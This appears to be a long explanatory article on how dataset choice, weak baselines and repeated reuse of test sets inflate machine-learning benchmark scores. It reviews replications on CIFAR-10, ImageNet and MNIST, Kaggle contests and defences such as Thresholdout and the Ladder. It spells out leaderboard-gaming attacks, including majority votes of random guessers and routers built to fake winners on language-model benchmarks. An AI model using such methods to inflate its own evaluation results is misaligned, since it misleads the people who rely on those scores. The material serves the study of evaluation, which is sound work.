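An author who compares two methods fairly on every dataset can still choose which datasets to use. If the two methods are equally good and each has an even chance of winning on any one dataset, the new method has an 86% chance of winning on at least three out of eight. Three datasets may be enough for a paper. Liao and colleagues took a random sample of papers from four major conferences, and of the 103 that used benchmarks, more than 65% had tested on three datasets or fewer.

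In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They took the scores of about 55 models, from the study by Narang and colleagues, on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages eight language tasks. There are 70 ways to pick four tasks out of eight. Across those 70 selections, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

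Only six of the 55 models ever came first, so the choice of tasks could decide which of the good models won, but it couldn't make just any model win. Many of the models were variants of the same network, so some of the changes in ranking were probably noise.

Authors have more freedom to choose their tests in fields with no agreed benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues single out recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers can fit the test to the model. In their first study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Critics of benchmarks dislike the concentration of research on a few datasets, but it at least limits this freedom. The field as a whole then chooses the datasets, though, and its choice can favour one kind of model for years.

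### Do re-tests exaggerate the problem?

People who re-test published methods tend to pick areas where they already suspect trouble, and a study that finds nothing wrong is probably harder to publish. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their modifications by hand and that their conclusion covers only those. The extended recommender study is less open to this objection because the researchers searched whole conference proceedings and took every paper that met their criteria. They still chose the field, though, and could test only 12 of the 26 papers. The other 14 lacked working code or usable data, and nobody knows how those methods would have done.

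Re-tests can also be unfair to the newer methods. When Musgrave and colleagues processed 256 images at a time instead of 32, one of the worst objectives in their main experiment caught up with the rest. Re-testers also often know more about tuning an old method than anyone did when the new one appeared, so some gains that vanish in a re-test may have come from comparisons that were fair by the standards of their day.

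For these reasons, a figure such as 11 out of 12 doesn't apply to machine learning as a whole. Estimating the overall share would require re-testing a random sample of papers from every field, and none of these studies did that. But the studies did cover the transformer and its optimizers, which are central to language models, and most of the gains there shrank or disappeared.

### How weak comparisons spread

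In Braganza's terms, comparing a new method with a weak baseline is close to the proxy axis, because it increases the gain that authors can report without improving the method. The practice can also pass from one paper to the next, as the models of selection require. Authors in metric learning copied the same low baseline scores for years. In recommender research, a 2017 system called neural collaborative filtering beat weak baselines and then became a baseline itself. Later authors often compared their work with it, although well-tuned older methods beat it on both of the datasets its inventors had used.

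A field can set a series of genuine records in this way without making progress. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues confirmed that one neural recommender from 2018 was always better than its 2015 predecessor, but a simple method beat both in most tests. Two other simple methods that did well in the re-tests had appeared at leading conferences, but few people cited them and researchers seldom used them as baselines.

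There is less evidence that competition caused this. The use of weak baselines is old, since researchers in document search complained as early as 2009 that their field's published improvements weren't accumulating. But none of the re-tests measured whether weak baselines have become more common, or whether papers that use them do better in peer review. Cost is another possible explanation. The experiments by Lucic and colleagues would take a single graphics processor almost seven years, and many laboratories copy old scores because they can't afford to rerun the older methods.

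Weak comparisons also seem to have affected what people published more than what they used. Narang and colleagues began their study because few proposed changes to the transformer had been widely adopted, and most of those changes then failed the test. SwiGLU passed, and by 2026 it was part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline. AdamW remained the usual optimizer despite years of claims that other optimizers were twice as fast. Because training a language model is expensive, developers have reason to try a method on a small scale before relying on it. However, Wen and colleagues believe that unfair comparisons also delayed the use of optimizers that really were better.

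## How far could repeated use of one test set inflate scores?

Even when two methods have been tuned equally and compared fairly, adaptive overfitting may have inflated both scores, because researchers have used the same test set for years to decide which changes to keep. In a 1973 textbook quoted by Hardt and Recht, Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this "training on the testing data" and warned that people often don't notice the problem until they get new test examples.

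Mathematically, the largest possible inflation depends on whether researchers choose their models before or after they see any scores.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose researchers write down k models before anyone draws a test set of n examples. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that test accuracy and population accuracy differ by more than ε:

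P(difference > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Statisticians call this the union bound. Applied to k models, it gives

P(any difference > ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the limit on the error in a score is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.2 points for 500 models and 3.0 points for a million. The error is of order √(log k/n), where k is the number of models and n the number of examples. It grows so slowly with k that one test set could serve an enormous number of models. The winner's curse remains, but even the luckiest of a million models would probably score at most three points too high.

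### Why the argument fails when scores guide the models

The union bound adds up each model's chance of getting a misleading score, over a list of models that must be fixed before anyone draws the test set. If the second model depends on the first model's score, the list must include every model the researcher might have built in response. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so there are up to 10,001 possible second models and about 100 million possible third ones.

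Hardt and Recht represent these possibilities as a tree that branches at every score. After k rounds, the tree contains up to (n + 1)ᵏ models. Replacing k with that number in the formula gives an error of order √(k·log n/n). On 10,000 examples, the limit is now 9.7 points after 20 models. After 500 models it is 48 points, which rules out almost nothing.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that large errors occur, since the real error could be far below the limit. Showing that they can occur requires constructing a sequence of models that produces them.

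### A majority vote of random guessers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described such a construction. In a slightly simplified version, the test has 10,000 yes/no questions and the researcher knows nothing about any of them:

1. Create 500 guessers that answer every question at random, and submit each one to get its score.
2. If a guesser scored below 50%, reverse all its answers.
3. Build a final model that gives, for each question, the answer that most of the 500 guessers now give.

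A random guesser's score has a standard error of 0.5 points, so it differs from 50% by an average of 0.4 points. After the reversals, the guessers are right about 50.4% of the time. An average question then gets 252 correct votes out of 500, with a standard deviation of about 11 votes. The final model is right whenever more than 250 votes are correct. Since 250 is 0.18 standard deviations below the average, this happens on 57% of the questions. On fresh questions the final model is right half the time, because its answers are still random guesses.

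The best single guesser would score only about 51.5%. As long as k is much smaller than n, the majority vote scores approximately

1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n)

The table compares the two for a test with 10,000 questions. True accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Guessers | Expected score of the best guesser | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| 2,000 | 51.7% | 63.9% |
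| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

The limit of 2.2 points for 500 models chosen in advance applies to the guessers but not to the vote, the only model that uses earlier scores. The vote depends on whether each of the 500 guessers scored below half, so it is one of 2⁵⁰⁰ possible models. For that many models, the formula gives a limit of 13 points, and the vote's error is 7 points. Errors of order √(k/n) are therefore possible, and the pessimistic argument is roughly right.

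Publishing less precise scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt showed that the attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle, the contest website, rounded scores to five decimal places, which would hinder the attack only on tests with more than ten billion examples. Even rounding to whole percentages wouldn't stop the attack in this example, because an attacker could ignore the guessers with a published score of 50% and combine the remaining 160 or so, and the vote would score slightly higher than before.

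Some ordinary research habits resemble the random-guessing attack. Hardt and Recht compare it to ensembling, the common practice of combining several models that each did well. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who, with no intent to cheat, selects promising variables and combines them. They randomly generated 10,000 variables and a set of yes/no labels for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. The analyst checked each variable on both sets, kept those that correlated with the labels in both, and built a simple classifier from them. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data.

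### The reusable holdout

The simplest defence is a second test set that nobody uses until the end. Kaggle ranks contestants on one part of its test data during a contest and chooses the winner on another. This keeps repeated submissions from inflating the scores that decide the prize, though they can still inflate scores on the public leaderboard. A research benchmark has no closing date, so there is no obvious time to use the second set. Collecting a new test set for every model would also work, but it is too expensive.

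Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed limiting what researchers learn from each test. Researchers can do what they like with the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which handles each model as follows:

1. Calculate the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, report the training accuracy. The program adds random noise to the threshold so that nobody can find out exactly where it is.
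3. If they differ by more, report the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people while revealing very little about any individual. Under this method, changing one person's record must hardly change the probability of any answer. Here the records are test examples, so researchers learn almost nothing about individual examples and can't tailor a model to them, whatever strategy they follow.

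Suppose a researcher asks about m models, B of them fail the check in the second step, and every answer should be within τ of the population accuracy. Ignoring smaller factors, the holdout then needs a number of examples of order

√B·log m/τ²

The number of models tested can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the number that fail can grow almost with its square. When a model passes, the researcher learns only that its training accuracy was about right, so passing models add very little to the risk of overfitting the holdout. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout reported the classifier's accuracy to within about four points. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

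However, the constants in the theorem are so large that 500 models, ten failures, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence require about 65 million holdout examples. The simulations worked with 10,000, so this requirement is very conservative, but the theorem guarantees nothing for test sets of the usual size.

Many modern neural networks create another difficulty because they fit their training data almost perfectly. A network might score 100% in training and 95% on the holdout, and nearly every such model would fail the check and use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the program can use any other estimate in place of the training accuracy. A score on separate validation data would therefore avoid this problem, at least until repeated use inflated that score too.

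### The Ladder

Answering every question accurately turns out to be harder than running a leaderboard. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can give accurate answers to more than about n² questions if each may depend on the earlier answers. Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard needs to be right only about the best model so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a fixed step η and treats each submission as follows:

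1. Calculate the submission's score on the test set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the best published score is 90% and the step is one point. A submission that scores 90.6% gets back "90%", as would one that scored 60%. A submission that scores 91.3% raises the best published score to 91%.

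The record can rise at most 100 times with this step, however many submissions arrive. A list of the submissions that raised the record, with each new record, describes everything the participants have learned. By Blum and Hardt's count, the full history of a million submissions takes about 2,900 yes/no answers to describe, whereas the majority-vote attack would extract a million answers. There are then far fewer models that someone might build in response, so the union bound becomes useful again.

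With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k now appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for models chosen in advance, but the error falls more slowly as n grows. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples, instead of four. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) showed that a version with added randomness has an error of order n^(−0.4), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than √(log k/n).

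These rates give only a weak guarantee for test sets of realistic size. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the theorem limits the error to about 16 points after 500 submissions and 19 points after a million. The limit hardly grows with the number of submissions, but it is much too loose to confirm a one-point lead.

The practical case for the Ladder rests on experiments. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step, requiring a new submission to beat the current leader by about one standard error of the difference between them. They ran the majority-vote attack on a simulated contest with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones. On a leaderboard like Kaggle's, the final submission scored much better than chance on the public labels but no better than chance on the private ones. Under the Ladder, the public score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random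 submission. If 500 random submissions arrive in random order, only about seven set a record, so an attacker has few submissions to combine.

They also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real Kaggle contest on photograph quality, which had 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore seems to do little harm to honest contestants. But we can't tell from this contest how much it helps in practice, because there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

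The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter alternative that runs a separate Ladder for each leaderboard position instead of each team.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts or code and test every change on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted, so ten decisions have at most 1,024 possible histories. The paper's method, REUSE, divides a fixed allowance for error among all the possible histories, so that each new test remains valid whatever the earlier decisions were.

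### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because few submissions can set a record when there is only one score. But language model benchmarks often cover several tasks, and users care about different ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studied leaderboards on which users may weight the criteria as they wish. Like the Ladder, such a leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best score so far, but it must be accurate for every weighting.

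Suppose three models arrive in turn, with these error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

With equal weights, B beats A, 40% to 50%. C then averages 50% and sets no record. But on the second task alone, C is 30 points better than anything before it. A leaderboard for users who care only about that task has to show C's score, which the Ladder with equal weights would have withheld.

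Allouah and Duchi define "frontier capacity" as the largest number of models that can arrive one after another, each beating all earlier ones by a given margin under some weighting of the tasks. For a single score and a margin of 10 points, it is 11. With ten tasks and the same margin, it is 101 if users may rank models on any one task at a time. If users may combine the tasks in any proportions, it grows exponentially with the number of tasks, at least for margins of about two points or less.

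Because of this exponential growth, on the order of log k criteria are enough for each of k submissions to be the best in some way. An attacker can then use every submission to ask a new question about the hidden data. The leaderboard has to publish an accurate score for each submission, and the attacker can work out the answer from that score.

For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order log k, the size needed grows with √k. If submissions rise from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, while √k becomes about 32 times as large. If a leaderboard publishes exact scores, its error can be of order √(k/n) on a test set of size n, so the test set would have to grow in proportion to k. Keeping the growth to √k requires adding carefully chosen noise to the scores, and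 no method can do better in the worst case.

The requirement is still of order √k even if the leaderboard gives no scores and only names an approximately best model for each weighting. Allouah and Duchi propose a "Frontier Ladder", which adds a model's results to its records only if they are clearly better than all earlier ones under some weighting, and adds noise to them first. This works well when there are few criteria. Restricting the weightings also helps, since rankings on one task at a time don't reach the √k rate until the number of tasks is of order k. But some users could then no longer compare models under the weighting that matters to them.

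### An attack on language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the theory on archived results from four benchmarks. They divided each benchmark's examples into three parts. They used the first to choose two language models with different strengths, the second as the leaderboard's test set, and the third as fresh data. They then created random "routers", each of which picks one of the two models to answer each prompt. They submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks.

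Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of leaderboard. One published a router's average score only if it set a new record. The other published a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker kept the promising routers and combined them by majority vote. Allouah and Duchi call the combined router a false winner if it beat all the genuine models on the leaderboard's test set but not on the fresh data. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark.

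| Benchmark | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score | Score gap, task scores | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

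The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on fresh data. The table gives the value that one trial in ten exceeded, so the typical gap was smaller. No final router came first on the fresh data in any trial.

Task scores made the attack more effective on all four benchmarks, as the theory predicts. But the single-score leaderboard also produced false winners in almost half of the trials. Unlike the Ladder, it published every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% of trials with a single score and 66.8% with task scores. Requiring larger improvements blocked more false winners but eventually hid real improvements too.

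These results all concern worst cases and don't measure what happens in ordinary research. The √(k/n) rate describes someone who extracts as much as possible from every score, and the routers were random rules built for that purpose. The number of submissions is plausible, since popular test sets see tens of thousands of evaluations, but those come from many researchers trying to build better models. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. One explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggested, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the record are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi's result weakens that explanation for benchmarks with many criteria, because developers can respond to clear improvements on many rankings. They leave open how often this misleads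 developers who aren't attacking the benchmark.

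## How much has reuse of test sets inflated scores in practice?

In the worst case, a few hundred submissions to a test set of 10,000 examples can raise a model's score several points above its true accuracy. Researchers who are only trying to build better models may inflate scores much less. Measuring the inflation requires testing existing models on new examples that weren't used to select those models. If the models do worse, either their old scores were too high or the new examples are harder, and it can be difficult to tell which.

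### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The 60,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords. The makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to pick out pictures that clearly showed one of ten things, such as a cat or a truck. After researchers had competed on the 10,000 test images for almost ten years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set from the leftover pictures:

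1. They found the keyword behind each CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which covered more than 95% of the dataset.
2. One researcher took the role of the students and chose about 9,000 candidates, following the original instructions.
3. A second researcher removed unclear pictures.
4. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures at random, giving each keyword the same share as in CIFAR-10, and replaced near-duplicates.

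They ran no models on the new images until the set was finished. They then tested 30 models, and every one did worse than on the original test set.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) added newer models and also rebuilt the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, using only those uploaded around the same time as the originals. At least ten online workers looked at each photograph, and the share who said it showed the intended class was its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

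"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for more than 30 CIFAR-10 models and by 11 to 14 points for more than 60 ImageNet models. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress, but the models' rankings hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
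|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On a graph of new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a straight line. In percentages, the lines were

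CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

### What the slope says about overfitting

A model's drop in accuracy has three possible parts: adaptive overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error in the new set. Sampling error is at most about one point on 10,000 images, so it can't explain an 11-point drop. The other two can't be distinguished using a single model, but Recht and colleagues at least partly separated them by comparing many.

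Newer models usually have higher scores, and they come after more years of tuning on the same test images. If the tuning inflated scores, it should have inflated theirs the most. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 80% to 90%, but four of those ten points come from overfitting. On fresh images of the same difficulty, accuracy would rise only from 80% to 86%, a slope of 0.6. The actual slopes were above 1, so each point gained on the old images brought more than a point on the new ones.

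Those gains on the new images are real, since nobody had tuned models on them. But the slope doesn't prove that the old scores weren't inflated. Recht and colleagues point out that overfitting might have raised every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Harder images can also raise the slope. If the new images doubled every model's error rate, a model at 90% would fall to 80% and a model at 95% would fall to 90%, giving a slope of 2 without any overfitting. In that case, a slope of 1.69 could mean that some overfitting had lowered it from 2.

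### Why accuracy dropped

Recht and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. About 800 of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, which made them easy, but this accounts for at most one percentage point of the drop. Retuning one network's hyperparameters on the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to its training data barely changed its accuracy on the other half.

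They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and on ImageNet they showed how much this could affect scores by building two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs. Compared with the original images, models scored about 2 points higher on the ten photographs per class that workers had selected most often, about 3 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and about 12 points lower on the matched set. Accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though workers had selected the photographs in each set more than 70% of the time on average and the researchers had checked the labels by hand.

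The drop was puzzling because the matched set should have been as easy as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would recognise an image. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time and is wrongly matched to the rigged ones. ImageNet's photographs had already been selected for clarity, but the Flickr candidates had not, so a Flickr photograph with a high selection frequency was more likely to have got it by luck.

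Engstrom and colleagues also calculated the effect in a simplified model. If n workers judge each photograph, a share n/(n + 4) of the new test set is as hard as ImageNet, and the rest is as hard as unfiltered Flickr photographs. The 4 depends on how the model assumes difficulty varies. With 10 workers, 29% of the set would be as hard as unfiltered photographs, and with 40 workers, 9% would be.

They then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Their workers were more carefully screened than the first group, but the original data showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers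 per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

The correction also lowered the ImageNet slope from about 1.1 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. This weakens the evidence against overfitting, because the slope could be as low as 0.92, in which case 8% of each gain would not carry over. Engstrom and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining 3.6-point drop came from overfitting. Some of it may come from further bias, because some workers are stricter than others and the original images had passed two rounds of selection, years apart. Even if the remaining drop were all overfitting, the inflation would be far smaller than the original drop suggested.

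### The lost MNIST digits

A better experiment would use fresh examples from the same collection as the old ones. This is possible with MNIST, whose makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 disappeared, but *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recreated them from the original government scans. The published description of the image processing was incomplete, so Yadav and Bottou adjusted their own version until its training digits matched the published ones almost exactly. The network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the recreated versions of those digits, so the reconstruction had not made them noticeably harder.

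Yadav and Bottou then tested a range of old and new methods on the 50,000 digits that nobody had used for 25 years.

| Method | Errors on the official test digits | Errors on the lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
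| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did slightly worse, but the order stayed the same except that VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which were almost level, swapped places. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, has hardly any settings to tune. Since it also did worse, the official digits may be a little easier. Almost half of them came from 48 Census Bureau employees, so they aren't a perfect random sample. But the nearest-neighbour error rate rose by only 8%, compared with 22% to 43% for the other methods, so there may have been some overfitting too. In absolute terms, no method in the table lost more than about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

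Yadav and Bottou also explain why a comparison between two models can stay reliable after their individual scores no longer are. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Only the first model is wrong on 40 of the digits, and only the second is wrong on 10. The difference of 30 errors is more than four times its standard error, which is √(40 + 10), or about 7. It would remain significant even as one of 4,500 comparisons planned in advance. But with only 50 planned experiments, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate is 0.5 points, more than the 0.3-point difference between the models.

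### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests provide fresh test data without anyone rebuilding the test set, because a private part of it decides the final ranking. Kaggle normally splits the examples at random, so the public and private parts should be equally difficult. If contestants have overfitted the public part, they will score lower on the private part.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 contests that ranked contestants by accuracy, the average public score was within about two points of the average final score, and was about as often below it as above it. The most popular contest, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 submissions and showed no large effect.

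Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public accuracy of these submissions was about one point higher than their final accuracy. In a speech recognition contest, the leaders' final scores were higher than their public ones.

They also calculated how often a random split of the test examples would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the contests they examined closely, especially among the leaders. Some overfitting probably occurred, but these test sets were so large that the calculation could detect differences too small to matter.

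Five accuracy contests had larger gaps. The largest was in a contest on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensor data, and its organisers confirmed that they had not split the data at random. Another contest had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had 90 public examples, one had 209 private examples and one had 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues did not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. Based on all the accuracy contests, they suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

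Reuse may inflate scores more on research benchmarks than these Kaggle results suggest. Kaggle contestants know that a hidden set will decide who wins, so they have a reason not to tune too closely to the public scores. Researchers using a permanent benchmark usually have no such reason. The contests also last only months, whereas people have used MNIST and ImageNet for many years.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

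Some researchers tune their models on the same data they use to report scores. The official test labels for ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, are not public, so researchers usually report scores on the validation data, which many also use to choose their settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) found this practice in the papers or published code for several well-known models, including the language model BERT.

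They then measured its effect on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified version of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. For each benchmark they chose eight networks and put each one through the following steps:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy.
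4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's. The result is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

They repeated this 30 times for each of the 40 pairs of network and benchmark, training 30 models each time and 36,000 in total. The inflation can't be negative, because both choices come from the same 30 models.

The table lists the benchmarks by the number of examples available for all three sets. A network "gains places" if tuning on the test set moves it up the ranking of the eight networks by average accuracy over the 30 runs.

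| Benchmark | Examples | Average inflation | Networks that gain places when only they are tuned on the test set | Networks that gain places when all are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
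| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In 35 of the 40 pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy between runs. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is mild. The comparison is somewhat generous, because noise between runs raises and lowers each network's accuracy equally often and shrinks when researchers average more runs, while inflation always raises accuracy and remains after averaging.

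Tuning on the test set can change a model's rank when only one researcher does it. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 networks gained places when each was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data. On MRPC, tuning on the test set raised BERT's accuracy from 82.3% to 83.8% and moved it from seventh place to fifth. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which a single model tuned on the test set climbed into the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards for drug properties.

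When every network was tuned on the test set, their scores rose by similar amounts and only two of the 40 gained a place. Both overtook a network that had been ahead by 0.3 points or less, and the best network stayed the same on all five benchmarks. These rankings use averages over 30 random splits, but a real leaderboard has only one test set. In a single run, tuning every network on the test set reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairwise comparisons on average, depending on the benchmark. Two runs tuned on validation data differed more, disagreeing on 2.5 to 7.2 comparisons.

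The inflation also did not carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 settings chosen by each of the two methods on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The two sets of settings did equally well, to within the noise.

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers who tune on the test set, which they don't recommend, should say so and compare their results only with others obtained the same way. Their experiment covers a mild form of reuse. They drew all 30 combinations at random without looking at earlier scores, so the much more favourable bound for models chosen in advance applies. A researcher who uses each score to design the next model might overfit more. The rebuilt test sets are better evidence of that risk, because they measured the result of years of such work by many people.

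### A contest with eleven tasks

The AssetOpsBench contest of 2025 had a very different outcome. Teams improved AI agents that answer requests about industrial equipment, such as listing the faults that a cooling unit's sensors can detect. One track focused on how the agents plan their work, and the other on carrying it out. All the agents used the same language model. During the contest, a public leaderboard scored them on 11 tasks that the teams couldn't see, and the organisers later tested each team's best submission on 11 other tasks.

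Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track, but −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track. The team that led the public ranking in execution fell from eight completed tasks to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

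Patel and colleagues conclude that a team's public standing in the execution track did not predict its performance on hidden tasks. This is not good evidence of overfitting, which would have made the public scores too high, because the average execution score fell by only 1.4 points, from 54.5% to 53.2%. Sampling error is a simpler explanation. With 11 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of 15 points, and one extra success adds 9 points. The 13 teams shared only five different public scores.

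In the planning track, the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones, a difference of a little more than one task. Teams may have overfitted the public tasks, or the hidden tasks may have been harder. The organisers had also picked each team's best public submission, so the winner's curse would have caused some drop even if neither was true.

The public tasks still largely decided the contest, because they counted for 60% of each track's score and the hidden ones for 30%. The team that had dropped from eight execution tasks to five won overall. A third measure was supposed to count for 10%, but it had almost no effect because the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have made the second-placed team the winner.

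### What small tests and few entrants change

A small test can scramble a ranking even if nobody has overfitted it. Let s be the standard deviation of the entrants' true accuracies and e the standard error of each score. If the errors are independent and both tests are the same size, the correlation between public and hidden scores should be about

s²/(s² + e²)

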